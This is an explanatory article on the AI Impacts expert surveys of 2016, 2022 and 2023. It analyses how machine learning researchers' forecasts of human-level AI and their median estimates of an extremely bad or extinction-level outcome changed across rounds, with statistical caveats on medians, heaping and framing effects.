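# Machine learning researchers' estimates of extinction risk in the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

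## What are the AI Impacts surveys, and what did they ask?

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of surveys about when AI will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research organization in Berkeley, California, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading machine learning venues. The wording of the questions hardly changed between rounds, so readers can compare answers from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

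### Who ran the surveys, and why

Katja Grace has led every round. Pillay (2024) described her in TIME as a co-founder of AI Impacts and the head of its research team. For the 2016 survey, she and John Salvatier worked with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, who were at Yale and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 2023 team included researchers from Oxford and the University of Bonn. Grace ran a fourth round in 2024.

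Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) originally justified the project on policy grounds. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, they argued that governments would need forecasts to prepare for AI, and that researchers' judgment adds information to directly measurable trends, such as the price of computing hardware. They also wanted a larger and more representative sample than earlier surveys had. On the survey's web page, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2016), the team gave a reason more closely related to risk. People had begun to say that worry about AI had gone mainstream among researchers, but public statements didn't show whether the worry was widespread or limited to a vocal minority.

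Grace replied to critics of the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025. She wrote that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, and that a survey can refute this assumption even if the respondents are poor forecasters. She added that every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future. She does not think the forecasts are highly reliable, and her co-authors have warned that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. A steady 5% could therefore accurately reflect what researchers think and still be a bad estimate of the risk.

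The 2016 results came out as a preprint in 2017 and in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2018. The 2022 results went up on the AI Impacts website on 4 August 2022, the day after the survey closed. They first appeared in a journal in October 2025, when the same journal published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which reports the 2022 and 2023 surveys together. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the research in that paper.

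### Whom AI Impacts invited

AI Impacts defined an "expert" as anyone who had at least one paper at a chosen venue in the year before the survey, regardless of seniority. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two large machine learning conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS in 2016) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). For the 2023 survey AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).

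| Survey | Field dates | Venues, with year of publication | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 (a random half of the authors) | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and JMLR, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% |

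In every round, the AI Impacts team collected authors' names from the published papers, looked for their email addresses, and wrote to them individually. The 2022 survey went to only half of the authors because AI Impacts was sharing the list with another survey team, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, or a donation to charity, for what the team estimated was a median of 16 minutes' work. The 2023 response rate excludes 1,607 email addresses that did not work.

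Statisticians call this design a repeated cross-section, because each round draws a new sample from whoever is publishing at the time. A researcher with a NeurIPS paper in 2015 and nothing since could answer in 2016 but would not qualify for an invitation in 2023. When a result changes between rounds, people may have changed their minds, or different people may have answered. A panel follows the same people from year to year. To build a separate "matched panel", AI Impacts also wrote in 2022 to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues.

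### How the surveys defined human-level AI

Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller (32 tasks in the first two surveys, 39 in 2023). They also gave their views on what had driven recent progress, whether progress would become explosive once machines did the research, and how much society should prioritize work on AI safety. The survey software gave each person a random subset of the questions, short enough to finish in about 15 minutes.

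The surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. The direct way was to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were told to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore arrive while most people still had jobs, as long as machines could do each of their tasks better and more cheaply. Respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

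This standard is more demanding than the one in an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about a machine that could do most human jobs about as well as an ordinary person. In 2016, Grace and colleagues adapted that definition by changing "most" to "every" and adding the condition about cost. Other things being equal, their version should produce later predicted dates.

The other version concerns full automation of labor (FAOL), and respondents answered several related questions before reaching it. In the 2022 questionnaire, part of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), they first estimated when machines could do each of four jobs better and more cheaply than people. The jobs were truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable,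 and estimated a date for that. The FAOL question came next. It defined FAOL as the point at which every occupation has become fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people do. This version omits the instruction to assume undisrupted science.

In all three surveys, respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Anyone citing when researchers expect "human-level AI" therefore has to say which question the estimate comes from.

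No respondent answered both the HLMI and FAOL questions. The software assigned people to one or the other at random, with more assigned to HLMI. In 2016, AI Impacts received 259 answers on HLMI and 97 on FAOL. It had 461 and 202 usable answers in 2022 (62% and 27% of respondents), and 1,714 and 774 in 2023 (62% and 28%). Because the assignment was random, a large gap between the two groups' answers is probably due to the wording rather than to differences between the people.

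Respondents were also randomly assigned, with equal probability, to one of two framings, which they kept throughout the survey. Those given the fixed-probabilities framing estimated the number of years until there was a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that the milestone would have been reached. Those given the fixed-years framing estimated the chance that it would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the last figure was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in the 2016 survey, which the team kept so that the surveys would stay comparable.

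Either way a respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fits a smooth curve to them (a gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and climbs toward 100%) and then averages everyone's curves. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that respondent *i* gives to HLMI within *t* years, the aggregate forecast for *n* respondents is

*F*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

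and the headline date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose that there are only two respondents, and that one gives HLMI an 80% chance by 2050 and the other 20%. The average is 50%, and 2050 becomes the forecast date, although neither of them named it.

### The risk questions

All three surveys included an identically worded question about the consequences of HLMI. Respondents were asked to assume that "HLMI will at some point exist" and to say how positive or negative they expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five kinds of outcome: "extremely good" (with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 5% reported in headlines is the median answer for the "extremely bad" category.

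Extinction is only an example of an outcome in this category, so a respondent could reasonably include the probability of a permanent worldwide dictatorship as well. The question sets no deadline and doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. In 2023 all respondents were due to receive this five-outcome question, and 2,704 of the 2,778 (97%) answered it. In 2022, 559 of 738 (76%) answered it, and only 73% of respondents finished the survey.

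To find out what people meant by "extremely bad", AI Impacts added more pointed questions in 2022. Each asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and in the time allowed, as the full texts in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) show:

- The any-cause version gives the cause as "future AI advances" and has no time limit. In 2022, 149 people answered it (20% of respondents), and in 2023, 1,321 (48%).
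- The loss-of-control version gives the cause as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", also without a time limit. In 2022, 162 people answered it (22%), and in 2023, 661 (24%).
- The 100-year version has the same cause as the any-cause version but adds the words "within the next 100 years". AI Impacts asked it only in 2023, and 655 people answered (24%).

The groups differ in size by design. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explained in the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they gave a question to more people when they thought it more important or when a larger sample would be more useful. Each person received only one of the three versions of the extinction question, and according to AI Impacts, 95% of 2023 respondents answered one. Some readers have wrongly concluded from the small groups that most respondents skipped the subject.

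These extinction questions differ from the five-outcome question in more than wording. They do not tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, so someone who doubts that it ever will may give a lower answer. They also include "disempowerment", which the questionnaire does not define. On a natural reading, it covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control of their affairs. All four risk questions cover outcomes besides extinction, so "extinction risk" is shorthand.

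The loss-of-control version of the question covers only one way AI advances could cause a catastrophe, and the 100-year version covers only part of the future. A consistent person would therefore never give either a higher probability than the any-cause version. But different people answered each version, so the medians can break this rule without anyone contradicting themselves, as AI Impacts noted of the 2022 answers.

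### Medians and means

The risk figures that people quote from these surveys are nearly always medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted, while the mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. If five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%. If the highest answer were 14% instead, the mean would drop to 6% and the median would stay at 5%. The real answers are lopsided in the same way. In 2023, the any-cause version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

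The forecast dates come from the mean of all respondents' probability curves, so a minority who sharply revise their views can shift the dates by years. The risk answers are summarized by their median, which similar revisions might not change.

Grace and colleagues found that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier on the high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) question and 48 years earlier on the full automation of labor (FAOL) question. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

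## How far did forecasts of human-level AI move?

The forecasts moved toward earlier dates almost entirely between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Over the previous six years, the HLMI forecast had hardly changed and the FAOL forecast had shifted to a date decades later. The table shows the years in which the aggregate forecast reached 10% and 50% in each survey, from Grace and colleagues' comparison of all three.

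| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The text of the same paper gives the 2016 midpoint for FAOL as 2136. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues' first paper put FAOL 122 years away in its body and 120 years away in its abstract. AI Impacts first published the 2022 midpoint for HLMI as 2059, but small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060, as Grace and colleagues explained in their preprint.

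From 2016 to 2022, the HLMI midpoint moved one year earlier, while the FAOL midpoint moved 26 years later. The FAOL midpoint then moved 48 years earlier in the 2023 survey. More than half of that shift reversed the previous rise, so the net change from 2016 to 2023 was 22 years.

The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving moved only two years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. On both questions, the 10% year was still slightly later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 one. Respondents had become much more confident that human-level AI would arrive by the middle of the century, but their earliest plausible date was no sooner than the 2016 group's.

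### How the team gets from answers to a date

To get each of these years, the team fits a gamma curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves. Before fitting, they discard unusable answers, such as those in which the probability of HLMI falls over time. In 2023 they entered "never" as 100 million years.

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. The team chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. Two numbers usually cannot satisfy three points exactly, so the curve is often a compromise. When *k* is 2, the probability of arrival within *t* years has a simple form:

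*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × exp(−*t*/*θ*)

In an invented example with two respondents, Ana gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, a 50% chance within 10 and a 90% chance within 23. Ben's answers are 16, 50 and 117 years. Curves with *k* = 2 fit both sets of answers to within about one percentage point, with *θ* = 6 for Ana and *θ* = 30 for Ben. Ten years after the survey, Ana's curve gives 50% and Ben's gives 4%, so the average is 27%. After twenty years, the curves give 85% and 14%, and the average is just under 50%. The aggregate forecast is therefore about 20 years, although the average of their 50% answers is 30 years.

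If someone who answers "never" takes Ben's place, the average cannot reach 50% at any realistic date, however sure Ana is, because half of the group contributes almost nothing to it. Very late answers have a similar but milder effect in the real data, flattening the later part of the aggregate curve.

The flattening of the curve matters most for full automation of labor (FAOL). Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recomputed the 2023 forecasts with the survey team's own method. The curve for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) rose from 20% to 50% in 16 years, while the FAOL curve took 59. On a curve that flat, a modest rise in respondents' probabilities brings the 50% year forward by decades. The 50% year moved 48 years earlier for FAOL and 13 years earlier for HLMI, but this does not mean that opinion about FAOL changed almost four times as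 much.

### Was the change real?

To check whether a few unusual answers explained the change, Grace and colleagues used Yuen's test, which compares two groups after removing the highest and lowest answers from each. Their bootstrap version of the test resampled the data many times to estimate how often chance alone would produce so large a difference.

The trimmed average time until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years (*p* = 0.0001). For FAOL it was 37.5 years shorter, with an interval from 13 to 62 years (*p* = 0.0052). Sampling error is a poor explanation for either drop, but the size of the FAOL drop is very uncertain. This test included only people who had the fixed-probabilities framing, about half the sample. It also compared years remaining rather than calendar dates, so the time that passed between the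 surveys accounts for about a year of each difference.

Forecasts for narrower skills moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when each of 32 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Twenty-one of the forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later. On average, the year by which respondents gave a task a 50% chance of being feasible moved 1.0 year earlier.

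Only seven of the 32 changes pass the usual 5% threshold on Yuen's test. All seven are toward earlier dates, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results. Each task had only about 250 answers even in 2023, so a real change of a year or two could easily have gone undetected. The clearest shift was for writing a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list, where the trimmed average fell by six years. AI Impacts put the new date at about 2030 in its summary of the results, compared with 2049 in the 2016 survey. The forecast for proving publishable mathematical theorems did not change.

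Grace and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and report that 15 had moved later and three earlier. Of the four named occupations, the predicted automation dates for truck driving, retail sales and surgery were also later in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016, while the date for AI research moved earlier.

The forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years closer, while the dates for particular tasks moved one year closer. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the listed tasks within ten years, which left little room for revision. More distant items generally moved further. On Yuen's test, the expected time until AI researchers become fully automatable fell by 22 years, and the expected time for the occupation each respondent thought would be among the last fell by 32 years. There was no detectable change for truck drivers. Respondents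 may also have revised their HLMI forecasts from a general impression of how fast the field was moving, rather than from forecasts for individual tasks.

### Why the level is less certain than the change

The surveys are much better evidence that researchers' forecast dates moved than of what those dates are. The midpoints for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) were 77 years apart in 2016, 104 years apart in 2022 and 69 years apart in 2023.

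Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. The questions about specific jobs that come before FAOL may have made people notice obstacles. It may also matter that the FAOL question does not tell people to assume that science continues undisrupted. In their preprint, they add two possibilities that came up when they tested the questions on researchers. Some people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Others may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility.

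A third set of questions offers a rough check. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Most respondents also reported that progress had sped up during their careers, which would make 19 years too long. But this is weak support for the HLMI date at best, because it concerns human-level performance in half of today's research areas rather than in everything.

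The forecasts also depend heavily on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away for people who named the year for a given probability, and 34 years away for those who named the probability for a given year. The raw answers, before curve fitting, show the same pattern. Adamczewski reports that the median respondent in the first group gave HLMI an even chance within 20 years, while the median respondent in the second gave it 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

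The two groups differed more on FAOL. The first group's median answer was a 50% chance within 70 years, while the second group's was a 10% chance within 50 years. At least half of the second group gave FAOL no chance of happening within ten years. Respondents were randomly assigned a framing, and a consistent forecaster would give compatible answers under either one, so the gap shows how loosely many respondents hold these numbers. The team knows of no evidence that either framing is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

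None of this weakens the finding much that the HLMI date came closer. The team used the same wording and the same split between framings in both surveys, so a bias that adds ten years to every answer would add ten years to both dates and leave the difference between them unchanged. More directly, even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is below the 37 years that the combined framings gave in 2022.

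The subtraction works less well for FAOL, because the effect of the wording does not appear to be constant. The gap between the two questions widened by 27 years from 2016 to 2022 and then narrowed by 35. Some of this may be noise, because few people answered the FAOL question in the first two surveys. As a single figure for the change between the last two surveys, 13 years is more reliable than 48.

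Forecasts also varied with respondents' backgrounds. Grace and colleagues found that in the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, those with first degrees from Asia still expected it 11 years sooner than all other respondents as a group.

### What a different method would give

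The headline years depend on the type of curve fitted to each respondent's answers and on how the curves are averaged, so another analyst could get different years from the same answers. Adamczewski tested this on the 2023 data and found that replacing the gamma curves with curves that pass exactly through all three of each respondent's points barely changed the aggregate forecast. This is surprising because he estimates that more than 15% of the gamma fits are extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, for example, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

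How individual answers are combined matters much more. He tried using the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which gives lower probabilities in the early years and higher ones later. The two differ because the answers are so lopsided. For 2080 and 2100, the FAOL answers form one cluster near 0% and another near 100%. An average of 50% early in the next century therefore combines very low and very high estimates, with few people giving a probability near 50%.

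Adamczewski also argued that the HLMI and FAOL answers should be combined into one forecast, because the questions are two framings of the same thing and readers will otherwise pick the number they like. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results. Seven reported a date for human-level AI; six of these gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. For the combined forecast, he prefers to weight the two questions equally and use the median.

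| Method, applied to the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation puts the FAOL midpoint at 2110, six years before the published 2116.)

The combined forecast of 2073 is a useful corrective to the habit of quoting 2047 on its own, but it has weaknesses too. It gives equal weight to two questions whose answers lie almost seventy years apart, and a different weighting would change the result. Adamczewski himself expresses only moderate confidence that combining the questions is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

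Adamczewski has a stronger case for reporting a range, together with the extent of disagreement. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. The narrow band around the curve in the published charts can be mistaken for agreement among respondents, but it shows only how precisely the team estimated the average. Because Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 survey, his figures bear on the level of the forecasts but don't show how large the shift since 2022 would be with medians.

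### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Some of the task forecasts can already be checked, unlike a forecast for 2047. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023), a blog post for the research organization Rethink Priorities, compares the 2016 forecasts with what AI could do by March 2023. By Levermore's count, respondents had expected nine milestones to be reached by then, and ten were.

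Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything later by a factor of 1.5 (0.26) or sooner by the same factor (0.29). This suggests that their forecasts were not badly biased in either direction, although 0.21 is only modestly better than the score for always saying 50%. Levermore warned that his judgments about which milestones AI had reached were somewhat subjective. He also saw little reason to think that accuracy on near-term tasks carries over to long-term questions.

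The 2023 forecasts for mathematics have fared much worse. One new item that year concerned "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as the Millennium Prize problems", and asked when AI could solve one from a list without further human input. Respondents put the 50% point 27 years away, in 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. AI did it in less than three years. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

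In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work. The dispute bears on whether the agents worked without human input but doesn't affect the earlier Erdős result.

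The milestone with the second-latest date was proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals "routinely and autonomously". Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2045. In early December 2026, djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That looks routine enough, but the milestone also requires the AI to come up with the theorems itself. People had posed these problems, so AI has clearly met only part of the milestone.

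A forecast of a 50% chance by 2050 leaves some probability for 2026, so one early success does not refute it. Still, being wrong by around twenty years about the two tasks that respondents placed furthest in the future reflects poorly on the forecasts. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary also pointed out that, under the definition of "feasible", a success can show that a forecast was too late, but the absence of one cannot show that it was too early, because a lab might have been able to do the task and never tried.

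HLMI is a far higher bar than any of these tasks, and by late 2026 AI had not reached it. Even AI research, the occupation whose forecast moved most between 2022 and 2023 among the four that the surveys named, still needed people. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes required a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*

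## Did the estimates of extremely bad outcomes stay the same?

The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, but the mean rose from 9% in the 2016 survey to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance fell by ten percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, researchers' forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive moved earlier.

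| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 10% or more | under half | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 0% | – | 25% | at most 36% |
| "Extremely good", median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Any-cause extinction question, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Loss-of-control extinction question, median | not asked | 10% | 10% |
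| 100-year extinction question, median | not asked | not asked | 5% |

Grace and colleagues published the 2016 medians in their first paper, and AI Impacts added the 2016 means when it reported the 2022 results. AI Impacts showed the rest of the 2016 distribution in a chart, without stating how many people answered 0% or at least 10%. The median was 5%, so fewer than half answered 10% or more.

The 36% upper limit for 2023 is also an inference. Grace and colleagues reported that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst category, so at most 36% gave the worst category a probability of zero.

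### Why the median hardly moves

People who estimate a probability without calculating it from a model tend to pick round numbers, such as 0%, 5%, 10% or 50%. Statisticians call this heaping. When the median is a round number that many people chose, many other people can change their answers without changing the median.

In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%, so the median had to be at least 5% and less than 10%. Few people write 6% or 8%, so in practice the median could only be 5% or slightly above.

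In 2022, *S*(10) was 48%. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had answered 10% or more, the share would have reached 50% and the median would have been 10%, double the published figure. Chance could easily have made that difference. If 48% of all the researchers in the survey population would have answered 10% or more, a random sample of 559 would put the share at 50% or higher roughly one time in six. With a median of 10% in 2022, researchers' estimate of the risk would have appeared to double since 2016 and then halve a year later.

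The 2023 median of 5% was less sensitive to small changes in the answers. About 42% of respondents answered less than 5% and 62% answered less than 10%, so the median fell well within the group that answered 5%. Raising it to 10% would have required about 320 people, 12% of the sample, to move from below 10% to 10% or more. Lowering it would have required about 210 people to drop below 5%.

AI Impacts gave further evidence of the pile of answers at 5% in its 2025 FAQ, while answering a different objection. Grace supposed that the 2023 data were missing the least worried 5% of people. The true median of the five-outcome question would then be the current 47.5th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

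The more worried respondents could change their answers a lot without affecting the median. If each of the 38% who gave at least 10% in 2023 had answered ten percentage points higher, the mean would have risen from 9% to nearly 13%, but the median would still have been 5%. The timing forecasts are averages, and averaging the risk answers too gives 9% for 2016, 14% for 2022 and 9% for 2023.

Heaping can also hide changes in one person's opinion. A researcher whose estimate drifts from 4% to 6% may well write 5% both times.

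People who give a round answer like 5% may not mean it literally. When AI Impacts first published the 2016 figure, it said the figure "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities". Grace later argued in the FAQ that someone whose real estimate was one in a million would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She added that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as careless ways of writing a tiny number. This is a good argument against reading 5% as practically zero, but a weaker one against reading it as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". People who use 5% in that way might keep giving the same answer despite a fair amount of news about AI.

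### Could the fall between 2022 and 2023 be chance?

The share giving at least 10% fell from 48% of 559 people to 38% of 2,704. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would typically vary from one pair of random samples to another, is

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points. The fall of ten points is a little over four times as large. If opinion had not changed, random sampling would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5.5 to 14.5 points.

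The mean also fell by five points, which is more than chance can easily explain. The standard error of the change is larger when answers are more spread out, but it would be only about 1.6 points even if everyone had answered either 0% or 100%, the widest possible spread.

These calculations account only for chance and assume that the two groups of respondents are comparable, although about a quarter of the 2022 participants did not answer this question. With that reservation, the share of respondents who gave a substantial probability to an extremely bad result clearly fell between 2022 and 2023, while respondents came to expect human-level AI sooner. Grace and colleagues mention the fall in the body of their paper, but their abstract gives only the 2023 level, and the steady median has had far more attention.

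### The people who gave very high probabilities

In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. Another 27% put it above 0% but below 10%, 39% put it at at least 10% but below 50%, and the remaining 9% put it at 50% or higher.

Grace singled out this last group in AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), which shows each respondent's answer as a column, sorted by the probability given to the worst category. She was most struck by one change from the 2016 chart, "the new big black bar of doom at the end". The share of people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance had grown from 3% to 9% in six years.

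The increase in the share of respondents answering 50% or more is unlikely to be a sampling accident. Even if only half of the 352 participants in 2016 answered the question, the increase would be more than three standard errors. It also had a large effect on the mean. If six people in every hundred move from a low answer to 50% or more, the mean rises by roughly three points, over half of its rise from 9% to 14%. In 2022, the 9% of respondents who answered 50% or more accounted for at least 4.5 of the mean's 14 points.

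The share of respondents who answered 50% or more had probably shrunk by October 2023. If it had still been 9%, those respondents would have contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the mean. The other 29% who gave 10% or more would have added at least 2.9 points, and the 20% who gave from 5% up to just under 10% would have added at least one. These minimums add up to 8.4 points, and the mean was 9%. The share could therefore have stayed the same only if nearly everyone in the top group answered exactly 50% and nearly everyone in the 29% answered exactly 10%.

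A similar estimate shows that the fall in the mean after 2022 involved more than people moving from 10% to 5%. If a tenth of the sample had made that move and nothing else had changed, the mean would have dropped by only half a point. In 2022, respondents who answered below 10% can have contributed only about one point to the mean of 14%, so those who answered 10% or above must have averaged around 27%. The same calculation gives around 20% for 2023, when fewer people answered 10% or above.

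The growth in very high answers between 2016 and 2022 therefore did not continue in 2023, at least on this question. The mean probability respondents gave to the worst category was the same in 2023 as in 2016.

### How the other four outcomes changed

Respondents had to divide 100% among five categories, so a lower probability for the worst one meant a higher total for the other four. The next table gives the median and then the mean for each category, from results published by Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts.

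| Long-run effect of HLMI (median / mean) | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% / 27% | 10% / 24% | 10% / 23% |
| On balance good | 25% / 30% | 20% / 26% | 25% / 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% / 20% | 15% / 18% | 20% / 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% / 14% | 10% / 17% | 15% / 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% / 9% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 9% |

Each respondent's answers add up to 100%, so the means do too, apart from rounding. The medians total only 80% in 2016, 60% in 2022 and 75% in 2023, because in most categories a minority of high answers pulls the mean above the median. The low total in 2022 is consistent with more respondents putting a large share of their probability on one category that year.

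The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes fell by five percentage points between 2022 and 2023. The mean for "extremely good" outcomes also fell, by one point, while the three middle categories rose. On average, respondents in 2023 considered both extremes less likely than respondents in 2022 had.

The median for "extremely good" halved between 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues conclude that researchers seem to have become somewhat less optimistic. Heaping can make such a change look larger than it was, because when few people choose a number between two popular round ones, a modest shift can move the median from one to the other. The mean fell by only three points, from 27% to 24%.

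The categories taken together provide better evidence for their conclusion. The mean probability of a good outcome of either kind went from 57% in 2016 to 50% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, while the mean for a bad outcome of either kind went from 23% to 31% and then to 27%. The 2023 respondents were more pessimistic overall than those in 2016, but gave the same average probability to the worst category. The additional pessimism was about outcomes that are "on balance bad", the only category whose median was higher in 2023 than in 2016.

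### Optimists who still gave 5% or more

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half (48%) of this group, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the net pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

These shares imply that about a third of the sample were net optimists who gave the worst category at least 5%. Since 58% of all respondents gave it that much, most of those who did were net optimists. Among the remaining respondents, including the few whose good and bad probabilities were equal, close to 80% gave it at least 5%.

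A typical worried optimist might give 25% to "extremely good", 35% to "on balance good", 20% to "more or less neutral", 15% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad". This person expects AI to turn out well but still sees a one in twenty chance of something like human extinction. The same person can therefore be optimistic about AI and concerned about its worst risks, though public arguments about AI often treat these as the views of two camps.

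Grace and colleagues also found a median of 5% for "extremely bad" among respondents in industry and in academia, among those who took their first degrees in Asia, in North America and elsewhere, and among both those who had thought more about the subject and those who had thought less. The median for "extremely good" varied from 10% to 15% across the same groups.

Comparing medians can miss moderate differences between groups, because the median can stay the same even when a tenth of the sample changes its answer. The share giving at least 5% is more informative. It was 62% among respondents with at least 100 citations and 56% among those with at least 10,000. It was 54% among people who had worked in their field for five years or more, 51% for ten years or more and 48% for twenty years or more, so the median in that last group must be below 5%. Grace and colleagues describe the effect of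 seniority as small, which is fair for citations but less so for time in the field.

### The extinction questions

The medians for the extinction questions also stayed the same between 2022 and 2023, at 5% for the any-cause version and 10% for the loss-of-control version. The 100-year version had a median of 5% in 2023.

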